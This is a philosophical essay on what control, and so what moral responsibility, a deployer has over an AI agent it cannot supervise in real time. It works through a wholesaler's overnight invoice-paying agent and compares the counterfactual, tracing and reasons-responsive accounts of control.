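# What control a deployer has over an AI system it cannot steer in real time

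## Deployers, real-time steering and three accounts of control

A deployer is a person or organisation that puts an AI system to work under its own authority, such as a bank that runs a fraud filter or a wholesaler that lets software pay its bills. Many of these systems are now agents, which plan and carry out many actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a bank connection, without a human choosing each action. A deployer may see none of an agent's actions and have no chance to correct them. It is then unclear what control the deployer had, though its control is the natural reason to hold it responsible for harm the agent does. Philosophers who work on moral responsibility have several accounts of control, most of which concern human beings acting for themselves, and three of these accounts give different answers for the deployer.

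The deployer decides which task an AI agent gets, what the agent can reach, when it must ask a person, who is on call, and whether it runs at all. The provider, the company that develops and supplies the AI system, trains the underlying model, decides what the model refuses to do, and can alter or withdraw it for every customer at once. The user gives the system instructions or receives its output, within the permissions the deployer has granted. One company can hold more than one of these roles. OpenAI builds agents and also uses them in its own research, where, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026), people still choose the priorities and decide whether to pause or deploy a system.

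A wholesaler, for example, has an agent settle its supplier invoices overnight. The agent makes 400 payments in eight hours, one every 72 seconds on average. A person must approve each of the 100 payments above €500. The other 300 need no approval, so up to €150,000 can leave the account in a night without anyone having looked at the invoices. One on-call employee can stop the agent.

*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) distinguishes operators, who take a direct part in what a system does, from enablers, who make its work possible without taking part in it. Enablers include designers, manufacturers and regulators. A fully autonomous machine has enablers but no operators. With the wholesaler's invoice agent, whoever approves a payment of €900 is an operator of that payment, but the 300 smaller payments have no operator. For those, the wholesaler is at most an enabler, which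 sounds much weaker than being in control.

### Why real-time steering fails

Real-time steering means observing and correcting individual actions before or as they take effect. For the wholesaler, someone would have to check each payment before the money goes out. If each check takes two minutes, 400 checks would take more than 13 hours, which is too long for an eight-hour night. Checking every step leading up to the payment would be harder still. If the agent takes ten steps for each invoice, such as opening it, matching it to an order and comparing bank details, with payment as the last, the person would have a new step to check about every seven seconds.

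Agents' speed is part of what makes them hard to steer in real time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks that they complete. METR attributes this largely to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write in one go what a person would write in several attempts. Having fewer actions to review doesn't help a supervisor much, because each one contains more to check.

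Human attention is also limited. OpenAI's researchers often run several agent sessions at once, and its research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. This figure counts running time, which is the right measure for supervision, although Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that it doesn't measure results and so is poor evidence of productivity. Even if every researcher did nothing but watch one agent at a time, they would see a little under a third of what the agents did.

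Even a supervisor with time to review the agent's decisions may not recognize a bad one. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note that autonomous machines often rely on intricate and opaque decision procedures, and a payment the agent made for a bad reason can look the same in the log as a sound one. The wholesaler could slow the agent down enough for a careful clerk to check its work, but it would then be paying for both and would lose most of what it wanted from delegating.

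Agents can also finish longer pieces of work than they could a year ago. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours a human expert would need, that it expects a model to complete half the time. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. According to the summary in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

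A time horizon describes how hard a task is, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can run alone. The two are related, since an agent working at five times human speed would finish a 40-hour task in one eight-hour night. The exact figures are uncertain. Human times for METR's newer tasks are mostly estimates, and *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the variation between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

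Success half the time is also far too low for software with access to a bank account, and METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Results on ordinary work are weaker. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. A deployer can now hand over a whole night's work, but it should expect some of it to go wrong while nobody is watching.

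### The responsibility-gap argument

Philosophers discussed this difficulty well before today's AI agents existed. Andreas Matthias (2004) used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which no person seems responsible for what a machine does, because it adapts its behaviour to its surroundings and nobody can fully predict it. Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the idea to war, using the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow considered the designers, the commander who sent the aircraft and the machine itself, and concluded that it would be wrong to hold any of them responsible.

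Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, reject the argument but lay out its steps clearly. Without the military setting, and with Matthias's point built in, it comes to this:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if that person had control over the conduct that caused it.
2. The people who design or deploy an autonomous machine do not have control over what it does once it is at work. (*This is the control premise, which the three accounts contest.*)
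3. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
4. So when an autonomous machine causes harm, no one is responsible.

Sparrow then adds the premise that the laws of war require someone to be responsible for killings, so nobody may fight with weapons that will routinely kill without anyone being responsible.

Sparrow rules out each candidate for responsibility on separate grounds. Designers set out to build a system that learns and adapts in ways they have not scripted, and the better they succeed, the less they can predict or control the result. The commander is roughly like an officer whose subordinate disobeys. She is responsible for what happens when others follow her orders, but not for what they do against them. Sparrow thinks the machine could be responsible only if others could punish it, which requires that it can suffer. A machine that can suffer would probably be a full moral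 agent, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would bring no moral gain.

The argument can be disputed at several points. Its list of candidates may be too short, since Simpson and Müller assign governments a responsibility for regulating how such machines are made. Someone might also argue that machines can bear responsibility. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks agree that this would close the gap, but their working assumption is that autonomous machines are only "minimal agents", which reason and act on their own but cannot respond to moral considerations. The control premise matters most for a deployer, because it is the step that exempts the deployer from responsibility.

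Simpson and Müller argue that a machine's autonomy does not make its deployer innocent. They compare the machine to a child soldier. A child understands enough of what it is doing to make its status as an agent hard to settle, but this does not excuse the adults who armed it and led it into the field. In a milder case, someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and then fails to go along is negligent, however nearly competent the learner is. Simpson and Müller accept that there can be a gap in responsibility in other cases. Two ten-year-olds murdered a toddler in 1993, and if the killers' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, then in their view no one was fully responsible for the death. The adults in the earlier cases differ because they entrusted a dangerous task to someone unfit for it and could see what was likely to follow.

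This seems right about the child soldier, but it settles less about the wholesaler, whose agent may be competent at nearly everything it does. The wholesaler can foresee that a few payments in several thousand will be wrong, but not which ones. Simpson and Müller address this kind of case too, by separating responsibility from blame. A company that sells an anti-malarial drug, knowing that it makes a small number of patients hallucinate, is responsible for those hallucinations even if it is not to blame for them. But they do not explain what control the company or the wholesaler had.

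These examples also depend partly on knowledge, which is a separate condition. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list three conditions for blame. One must be a moral agent, have had causal control over the action or its consequence, and have known, or been in a position where one should have known, that the action was wrong or would have unacceptable results. It is possible to have either control or knowledge without the other. Suppose that a fraudster has altered a supplier's bank details so well that no reasonable check would have caught it. The wholesaler could have prevented the payment by setting a lower limit, so it may have had control, but it had no way of knowing that there was anything to prevent. Conversely, if the on-call employee sees a wrong payment in the log a second after the money has gone, the employee knows everything relevant but can do nothing about that payment.

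A third difficulty is that investigators may be unable to find out who was to blame after a harm occurs, which is easy to confuse with the deployer's own lack of knowledge. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes dividing the concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps", where it is hard to identify the person to blame, and "control misalignments", where control is wrongly distributed. Better records would help with the first problem but might not help with the second. In their joint paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that the real danger lies in "control gaps", where an artificial agent has less control than it would need to keep its risks morally acceptable.

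### Three accounts of control

The control premise is true if "control" means real-time steering, because the wholesaler does not steer 300 of its payments. But the first premise, that responsibility requires control, is then hard to believe. An engineer who puts too much sand in the concrete is responsible when the bridge falls, even though he is nowhere near it at the time. The argument needs a single meaning of "control" that makes both premises true. Each of the three accounts supplies a meaning on which the deployer may have had control after all. Suppose, for example, that the agent pays the same €480 invoice twice one night.

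On the counterfactual account, a party controls an outcome if choosing differently would have changed it. The wholesaler controlled the second payment if another choice open to it, such as setting a €400 limit, would have prevented the payment. Johannes Himmelreich uses this account to answer the responsibility-gap argument.

In the reasons-responsive account of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, one controls conduct if the process that produces it recognises the relevant reasons and acts on them, and if that process is one's own. The first condition requires the agent to be able to register that an invoice has already been paid and to hold back a second payment for that reason. The second raises the question of whether a process that runs inside a provider's model can count as the wholesaler's own.

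On the tracing account, someone can be responsible for an outcome they did not control at the time because they controlled an earlier choice that led to it. The standard example is a drunk driver, who can no longer drive safely but could have decided, while sober, not to take the car. For the wholesaler, the earlier choice was to set the limit at €500 and turn the agent on, perhaps without asking whether the agent checks for duplicates. Tracing does not replace the other two accounts, because it does not explain what made the earlier choice a controlled one.

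The difference between the counterfactual and the reasons-responsive accounts rests on a distinction that Fischer (1999) draws in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*. Control is "regulative" when it includes real alternatives, so that the person could have made things go otherwise. A person has "guidance control" when they guide their behaviour as people do when they act freely, whether or not any alternative was available. Fischer and Ravizza illustrate this with a driving-school car. The learner turns right in the normal way, by deciding to and moving the wheel. The instructor has a second set of controls and would have forced the car right if the learner had tried to go anywhere else. The learner therefore had guidance control of the car but not regulative control. Fischer holds that responsibility requires only guidance control.

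Whether Fischer is correct about this matters in practice to the wholesaler. If the deployer needs regulative control during the night, the wholesaler depends heavily on the on-call employee, who is the only person able to change what happens to the unapproved payments at that time. If guidance control is enough, the wholesaler could be in control even on a night when that employee slept through every alarm, provided that the agent acted on the wholesaler's reasons and its workings count as the wholesaler's own.

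## The counterfactual account: control as what the deployer could change

On the counterfactual account, a deployer may have controlled an outcome if an earlier choice would have changed it, even if that choice was no longer open when the harm happened. The wholesaler may have controlled a payment that left the account at three in the morning, whether or not anyone was awake, if it could have kept the agent switched off at six the evening before.

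Himmelreich (2019) defends a careful version of this account in his reply to the responsibility-gap argument, where the deployer is the commander of an autonomous weapon. He rejects only the control premise and grants the rest for the sake of argument.

### Robust tracking control

Himmelreich calls his notion "robust tracking control". A person has control over whether an outcome occurs if:

1. there is an order that the person can give;
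2. if the person gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
3. if the person did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

"Order" is meant broadly here and, for the wholesaler, includes switching the agent on, writing its instructions and choosing its settings. To control an outcome, it is not enough to make it more likely. The outcome has to be almost certain with the order and almost impossible without it. A shop that advertises umbrellas will probably sell more of them, but it does not control whether a given customer buys one, since some would have bought one anyway and most still won't.

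The phrase "in all relevantly similar situations" excludes luck. Philosophers usually count a claim of the form "if she gave the order, the outcome would occur" as true if the outcome occurs in the situation where she gives the order that is closest to the actual one. If she actually gave the order and the outcome occurred, the closest situation is the actual one, so the claim is automatically true. A gambler who bets on red and wins would then control his win, because he won when he bet and would not have won without betting. Himmelreich avoids this result by also considering other spins of the wheel. The gambler loses on about half of them, so clause 2 fails.

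Himmelreich does not say which situations are relevantly similar, and he notes that people who use this kind of definition normally leave the matter open. That may be harmless for a weapon that behaves the same way every time, but an AI agent can handle the same invoice correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, using twelve metrics of reliability, including consistency across runs and robustness to small changes in circumstances. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Clause 2 depends on reliability, so a deployer may gain less control from a more capable agent than its accuracy scores suggest.

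### Particular and probabilistic outcomes

In Himmelreich's Command 1 case, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb an enemy compound at a set time, and the weapon does so. If the weapon works reliably, it would bomb the compound in every similar situation in which she gave the order, and it would not bomb the compound if she gave no order. Himmelreich also assumes that no second commander has authority over the same area. She therefore controls the bombing, even though a machine carries it out. The wholesaler would have the same control over a payment if it told its agent to pay one named invoice at two in the morning. Command 1 refutes the general claim that nobody controls what an autonomous machine does, but a wholesaler that had to name every payment would have little use for an agent.

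Command 2 is closer to how people use agents. The commander orders the weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and nobody stays in contact with it. The weapon finds a target that it can attack only if it acts immediately, correctly judges it to be legitimate, and bombs it. The commander does not control whether the weapon bombs this target, because there are similar situations in which she gives the same order and the weapon picks another target or none at all. Clause 3 holds, because the bombing would not happen without her order, but clause 2 fails.

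To identify what the commander does control, Himmelreich distinguishes a *particular outcome*, in which the weapon goes out and bombs this target, from a *probabilistic outcome*, in which it goes out and bombs some target or none. Each can be treated as a set of possible situations, and the second set contains the first. If the commander gives the order, one of the situations in the larger set will come about, and if she doesn't, none will, so she controls the probabilistic outcome. In some of these situations the weapon bombs the wrong people, so Himmelreich concludes that she controls the risk of harm but not the particular harm.

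He says the same about Sparrow's case, in which the weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The commander has the same control whether the weapon mistook them for legitimate targets or meant to kill them regardless, because she took the risk of both when she sent it out.

Many people will feel that this lets the commander off too lightly, and that she is responsible for the deaths of these soldiers and not just for a risk. Himmelreich presents the disagreement as a trilemma, three claims that cannot all be true:

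1. The commander does not control whether the weapon bombs these particular soldiers.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the bombing of these particular soldiers.

Fischer and Ravizza would reject claim 1 because they use a less demanding notion of control. Several groups reject claim 2, including people who think someone can be responsible for outcomes that depend on luck, and tracing theorists, who require control only over an earlier choice. Himmelreich rejects claim 3. He thinks our intuitions are a good guide to whether the commander is responsible and to what others may demand of her, but a poor guide to exactly what she is responsible for.

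To support this, Himmelreich describes a killer who has two victims at his mercy and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer switches it on, and the first victim dies. The killer controlled whether one of them would die, but not which one. Nobody would excuse him on that ground, and Himmelreich thinks his control over the wider outcome is enough to make him responsible.

The comparison is imperfect because the killer has bad intentions, which the commander may lack, and his machine is certain to kill someone, whereas her weapon may not harm anyone who should have been safe. Himmelreich addresses the first difference with another case. A mountain-rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous, and both the climber and one ranger die. The commander may have done nothing blameworthy, but people can fairly ask the commander to explain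 taking the risk. The rescue might also have ended without a death, so the case partly addresses the second difference too.

Rejecting claim 3 leaves the responsibility gap open in one sense, however. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons, points out that those who believe in the gap use the term narrowly, to mean that nobody can hold a weapon's users morally responsible for the harmful events it causes. Himmelreich holds the commander responsible for taking a risk, which does not close the gap in this narrow sense. Whether that matters depends on whether an explanation of the risk gives the victims everything they are entitled to.

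Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, gives a reason to doubt that it does. He borrows a case from Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver is driving carefully but still runs over a child. Kiener argues that the driver must answer to the parents for the accident itself, and that it would be disrespectful to dismiss it as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. An equally careful driver who took the same risk on the same road but hit nobody owes no one such an explanation. Himmelreich could reply that both drivers are responsible for the same thing and that the accident only gives someone a reason to ask about it. I expect a supplier whose money has gone to a fraudster would care little about the difference, as long as the wholesaler has to answer the question.

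### What the wholesaler controls

Suppose that each of the wholesaler's 300 unreviewed payments has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The expected number of errors in a night is 300 × 0.01 = 3. The chance of a night without any errors is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951,

or about 95%. If every night is like this one, Himmelreich's clauses give the following results.

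| Outcome | With the agent on | With the agent off | Does the wholesaler strictly control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets one particular payment wrong | 1% of nights | Never | No |
| The agent gets at least one payment wrong | About 95% of nights | Never | No |
| The agent makes 300 payments, each with a 1% chance of error | Every night | Never | Yes |

Strictly, then, the wholesaler does not even control whether the night's payments will include an error, because about one night in twenty has none. But in five nights the agent makes 1,500 unreviewed payments, and the chance that all of them are correct is about 3 in 10 million. The longer the wholesaler leaves the agent on, the closer it comes to controlling whether there is at least one error, although it gains no more control over any particular error.

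The 95% figure assumes that errors are independent, which they may not be. One agent makes all the payments, and it may misread the same date format on every invoice. In the most extreme case, it gets every payment right on 99 nights out of 100 and every payment wrong on the other. Each payment still has a 1% chance of error and the expected number of errors per night remains 3, but the chance of at least one error on a given night falls from 95% to 1%. A wholesaler that knows only the error rate per payment controls whether it takes the risk, but it can't tell whether to expect a few mistakes most nights or hundreds on one night every few months.

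Himmelreich's definition is also stricter than the ordinary idea of being able to prevent something. The wholesaler could have prevented the duplicate €480 payment by setting a €400 limit. But with the limit at €500, the agent makes this mistake in only a few of the relevantly similar situations, so clause 2 fails. Himmelreich offers his clauses only as a sufficient condition for control, and he uses a demanding one because that concedes more to his opponents. Someone who thinks the power to prevent a harm is enough for control can drop clause 2 and say that the wholesaler controlled the duplicate payment.

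### The intervener who never acts

Harry Frankfurt's best-known example is a problem for both the strict and the looser version. It targets the principle that a person is responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. This principle has had broad support, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), but Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) argued that it is false.

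In Frankfurt's example, a man called Black wants Jones to do something but would prefer not to reveal himself. Black is good at telling what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would make him decide and act as Black wants, by threatening him, hypnotizing him or interfering with his brain. As it happens, Jones does it for his own reasons, and Black never acts. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thinks he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Black's presence does not help explain what Jones did, since Jones would have done the same if Black had not been there. Frankfurt proposes instead that a person is not responsible for doing something if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

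Frankfurt adds that a machine could take Black's place. Suppose the wholesaler's parent company has installed a scheduler that starts the agent at midnight whenever the finance manager has not already started it. One evening she starts it at eleven, for her own reasons. If she hadn't, the agent would have run anyway and put the same money at risk. Clause 3 therefore fails, and she does not have robust tracking control over the risk. But it would be strange to excuse her because of a scheduler that did nothing and that she may not have known about.

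Himmelreich could point out that a person who fails a sufficient condition for control may still have control, but then something other than robust tracking control would have to explain why the manager is responsible.

Another reply, explained in the course notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, is the "flicker of freedom". Black can step in only if he detects some sign that Jones is about to decide otherwise, and it is up to Jones whether he gives that sign. So Jones has a small alternative. The manager similarly controls whether she is the one who starts the agent. But this alternative seems too small to matter. Frankfurt accepts that it is up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because Black intervenes, and still thinks that Jones's inability to avoid the act is irrelevant. In the manager's case, the reply shows that she controls who starts the agent, but the suppliers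 care about whether it runs.

*Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer 1997) offers a better repair. Fischer calls an event a "triggering event" if it would start a chain of causes leading to the same consequence. To test whether a consequence depended on what someone did, he imagines that the person acted differently, without adding any triggering events that did not actually happen. The scheduler did not actually start the agent, so we imagine that the manager left the agent off and the scheduler still did not start it. The agent then does not run, so the risk depended on her after all. But Fischer uses this test as part of a theory of guidance control, which people can have without any real alternatives. A counterfactual theorist who borrows the test is no longer asking what the manager could really have changed.

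The counterfactual account does better when someone fails to act. Fischer discusses two cases from Alison McIntyre about a forest ranger who could apparently stop a fire by burning the timber in its path, but decides not to. In the first, the ranger's fuel tank has leaked and the matches are wet, so an attempt would have failed. In the second, the equipment works, but a neurologist monitoring the ranger's brain would have prevented any decision to try. The ranger could not have stopped the fire in either case, but seems responsible for its spread only in the second. McIntyre explains this by asking what would have happened if the ranger had decided to act and tried. Fischer reaches the same verdicts through guidance control.

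McIntyre's question helps determine what an on-call employee who ignores an alarm is responsible for. If the stop button was broken, the employee is responsible for not trying to stop the agent, but not for the payments that followed. If the button worked, the employee can't escape responsibility by arguing that someone would have talked them out of pressing it.

### Two people who could each stop the agent

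Suppose the on-call employee and the treasurer can each stop the agent, but neither does while it pays a fraudster. Both were in control by the ordinary test, since either could have saved the money. The strict definition implies that neither was, because in similar situations one of them does nothing and the other stops the agent, so whether the money is saved does not track either person's decision. If stopping the agent requires both of them to agree, neither was in control even by the ordinary test, because acting alone would have changed nothing.

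The arrangement that requires both of them is a case of overdetermination, in which either of two things is enough for an outcome, so the outcome does not depend on either one alone. The usual example is two assassins whose bullets hit the victim at the same moment. Himmelreich sets this problem aside and assumes that the areas people control do not overlap. A deployer can meet this assumption among its own staff by naming one person who decides, but it cannot stop the provider from also being able to withdraw the model.

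Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, suggest a way to keep the counterfactual test. They count the fewest other things that would have to be different before the outcome depended on a given person. If that number is N, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to change sides before any one vote decided the election, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1.

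The same calculation works for the wholesaler. If the agent stops only when both the employee and the treasurer agree, the treasurer's decision is the one thing that must change before the employee's inaction makes the difference. The same is true in reverse, so each has a degree of 1/2. If either can stop the agent alone, no change is needed and each has a degree of 1.

These numbers are not shares of a fixed total, since they add up to 2 when either person can stop the agent and to 11/6 for the eleven voters. Kiener, following Michael Zimmerman, similarly argues that a person can be fully morally responsible without being solely responsible. In his example, an engineer's software and an operator's settings would each have been enough to make a self-driving car crash, although neither person was at fault. Kiener holds both fully answerable, because another cause does not excuse either of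 them. He also thinks people are either answerable or not, though their degree of responsibility may affect whom it is appropriate to ask first.

Chockler and Halpern warn that their measure leaves out intentions and alternative actions, both of which matter morally. But it preserves the idea of dependence in cases of overdetermination, which is all the counterfactual account needs from it.

### Bystanders

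The power to prevent harm is common. The wholesaler's bank could have frozen the account, the provider could have withdrawn the model that night, and a supplier who noticed the duplicate payment might have telephoned. If being able to prevent the second €480 payment is enough for control, all of them had control. Himmelreich's stricter clauses do not reliably exclude them. While the agent is running, for example, the bank can end the risk by freezing the account, and the risk continues if it does not.

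Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, describe the same difficulty for counterfactual theories of causation. A homeowner goes on holiday, the weather is hot and dry, her neighbour does not water her flowers, and the flowers die. They would have lived if it had rained or if the neighbour had watered them. Some philosophers think the weather caused their death and the neighbour did not, but their death depends on both in the same way. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) has a similar example with a gardener, whose job is to water a flower, and a queen, who could also have watered it. Only the gardener's failure to water the flower seems to be a cause of its death.

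Halpern and Hitchcock's solution is to rank possible situations from more to less normal, and use the ranking to judge how good a candidate each event is for being called a cause. In the example of the gardener and the queen, the gardener normally waters the flower and the queen does not, so his failure to water it is a cause and hers is not. The wholesaler likewise departs from what others may expect of it when it turns on an agent without checking how the agent handles duplicates, while a bank that leaves a customer's account open is doing what banks normally do.

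This works, but it means that counterfactuals alone do not pick out the deployer. Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave open what should count as normal, and they see it as an advantage that people can agree on all the facts about dependence and still disagree about causes. That openness could be a problem for deployers' victims. If every wholesaler begins to run unsupervised agents overnight, doing so becomes normal in one sense, and the case for treating it as the cause of a loss weakens. To avoid this, "normal" would have to mean what a wholesaler *ought* to do, whatever its competitors do.

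Kiener's account includes such a duty. On his view, a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. The wholesaler meets both conditions, but a passer-by who could have warned the wholesaler has no such obligation. Kiener accepts that the provider may well meet both conditions too, along with engineers, testers and regulators. He thinks the trouble with AI is that too many people are responsible. Nobody can feasibly hold all of them to account, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

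The wholesaler can accept this result, because it does not need to be the only party in control. But it cannot use the counterfactual account alone to show why its control matters more than the bank's.

### Control over whether to deploy

Himmelreich's probabilistic outcome is that the weapon goes out and bombs some target or none, which is true whatever happens once the weapon is out. The wholesaler's equivalent, that the agent runs and makes some errors or none, is just as uninformative. A critic could say that Himmelreich has shown only that deployers control whether they deploy, which nobody doubted. A careful deployer and a reckless one would then have the same control over the same outcome.

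The critic is right about the outcome as Himmelreich describes it. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a particular outcome can be and still belong to a probabilistic one, and he does not put numbers on the risk, but one can add them. "The agent makes 300 unreviewed payments, each with a 1% chance of error" is much more specific than "the agent makes some errors or none". A lower limit that left only 150 payments unreviewed would reduce the expected number of errors from 3 to 1.5, and the chance of at least one from 95% to 78%, if those payments were no more error-prone. So the wholesaler chooses among many different risks, and switching the agent off is only one of its options.

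Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame is one way to measure this. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should expect to have, given what they know before acting. In Chockler and Halpern's example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. By the same calculation, a wholesaler that knows its agent's error rate and switches the agent on has a degree of blame of 0.01 for an error in any particular payment, and about 0.95 for there being an error at all. A reckless wholesaler whose agent has a higher error rate has a higher degree of blame. "Blame" is a technical term here, and a wholesaler with good reasons for taking the risk may deserve none in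 the ordinary sense.

Deployers can also control particular outcomes, not only their probabilities. Nathan Wood, writing about weapons that select and attack targets without human input at the time, argues that people can keep clear lines of responsibility and control by setting operational constraints and targeting parameters in advance. The wholesaler's €500 limit is such a constraint. If the payment software enforces it, no payment above €500 goes out without approval on any night when the limit is in place. Without the limit, the agent would pay the 100 larger invoices without approval. Blocking unapproved payments above €500 therefore satisfies clauses 2 and 3, and it involves more than deciding to deploy.

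The view that deployers should answer for risk has independent support. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that the important question about an autonomous machine is whether its level of risk is morally acceptable. When someone is to blame for its harms, they assign indirect blame to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. They don't list deployers, but the invoice example suggests that they should. The provider may determine how often the agent makes mistakes, but the wholesaler decides how many payments it makes without review and how large they can be.

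Oimann groups views like Himmelreich's with attempts to close the responsibility gap by appeal to military hierarchy. She worries that, because autonomous weapons are so hard to predict, a commander might end up responsible merely for holding that position. Himmelreich replies to worries of this kind that anyone can foresee that a machine will sometimes make mistakes, and that armies test their weapons before using them. This is a fair answer for a wholesaler that has tried its agent on a few thousand old invoices, but a weaker one for a deployer whose agent does untested work. Such a deployer knows that something may go wrong, but not whether the chance is 1% or 20%.

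A deployer that knows the exact risk may still lack some control. Suppose two wholesalers have agents with the same 1% error rate. One agent makes mistakes when a scanned invoice is too blurred to read. The other reads every invoice perfectly but sometimes ignores the instruction not to pay twice. Under Himmelreich's definition, the two wholesalers have the same control, because it has no condition about what an order says or why the machine acts as it does. Most people would rather employ the first agent, and would say that its owner has more control over it.

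## The reasons-responsive account: control as a system that acts on the deployer's reasons

On the reasons-responsive account, control depends on how the process behind an action responds to reasons. This can explain why the two wholesalers seem to differ in control. One wholesaler's agent misreads blurred scans but would hold back a duplicate payment if it could read the invoice, whereas the other's detects the duplicate and sometimes pays it anyway.

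Fischer and Ravizza developed the account for individual people in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). The account's core claim is that a person has guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from the person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism (Todd and Tognazzini, *A Problem for Guidance Control*, 2008).

Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, uses "mechanism" to mean roughly the "way" an action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation as opposed to direct stimulation of the brain. One tests a mechanism by holding it fixed and imagining it at work in circumstances where there is good reason to act differently. Himmelreich's clauses also use imagined situations, but in Fischer's test they serve only to describe a disposition of the process that actually ran.

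This handles the case of the finance manager well. She started the agent at eleven, and a scheduler would have started it at midnight if she hadn't. Her deliberation led her to start it, and would presumably have led her to leave it off if the bank had warned her of a fraud that evening. The scheduler is a different mechanism that never operated, so it doesn't affect her guidance control.

### Receptivity and reactivity

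Being responsive to reasons takes both receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to choose and act according to them. Fischer and Ravizza require much more receptivity than reactivity, so they call the combination "moderate" responsiveness.

A mechanism is *regularly receptive* if there are possible situations in which the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the person recognises the reason. These situations must also form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral. In Todd and Tognazzini's example, someone buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. Unless she can explain this, she does not seem responsible even for buying the $50 ticket.

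A mechanism is *weakly reactive* if, in at least one possible situation, the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza require only one such situation because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that if a mechanism can react to one such reason, it can react to any.

A weak requirement makes sense because people often do things they know they should not. If control required them to act on most of the reasons they recognise, many of them would have an excuse for doing wrong.

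But weak reactivity may be too weak a requirement. Alfred Mele describes Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, though he would leave if it were on fire. Fred's mechanism is weakly reactive, so he counts as responsible for staying indoors when there is no fire. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) is unsure what to say about Fred but would accept a stronger requirement. He suggests "spheres of responsiveness", so that reacting only in extreme circumstances may not be enough, and admits that their borders may be hard to draw.

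Control over software seems to require more than weak reactivity. An invoice agent that is told not to pay any invoice twice, and obeys in only one case out of 100, is still weakly reactive. Acting on a reason once may be evidence that a person has a general capacity she fails to use at other times, but for a trained model it may show only that one wording of the instruction happened to work. The deployer therefore needs to know how often the agent acts on the reasons it registers.

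### Ownership

A person could respond well to reasons because someone had secretly hypnotised her or stimulated her brain. Fischer and Ravizza don't think she would be responsible for what she did, so they add that the mechanism must be her own. She makes it her own by "taking responsibility" for it, which has three conditions:

1. She sees that her choices have effects in the world.
2. She accepts that she is a fair target for reactions such as resentment and gratitude because of how she acts.
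3. She holds both of these views because of her evidence, in an appropriate way.

People normally come to meet these conditions gradually, as they grow up, and do not have to take responsibility for each decision separately.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) illustrates ownership with someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows that the procedure is random, and she has to accept that others will hold her accountable for the result. She lacks guidance control over which side comes up, because a coin doesn't respond to reasons. But the example suggests that people can own a decision procedure that runs outside their heads.

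### From a person's mind to a system

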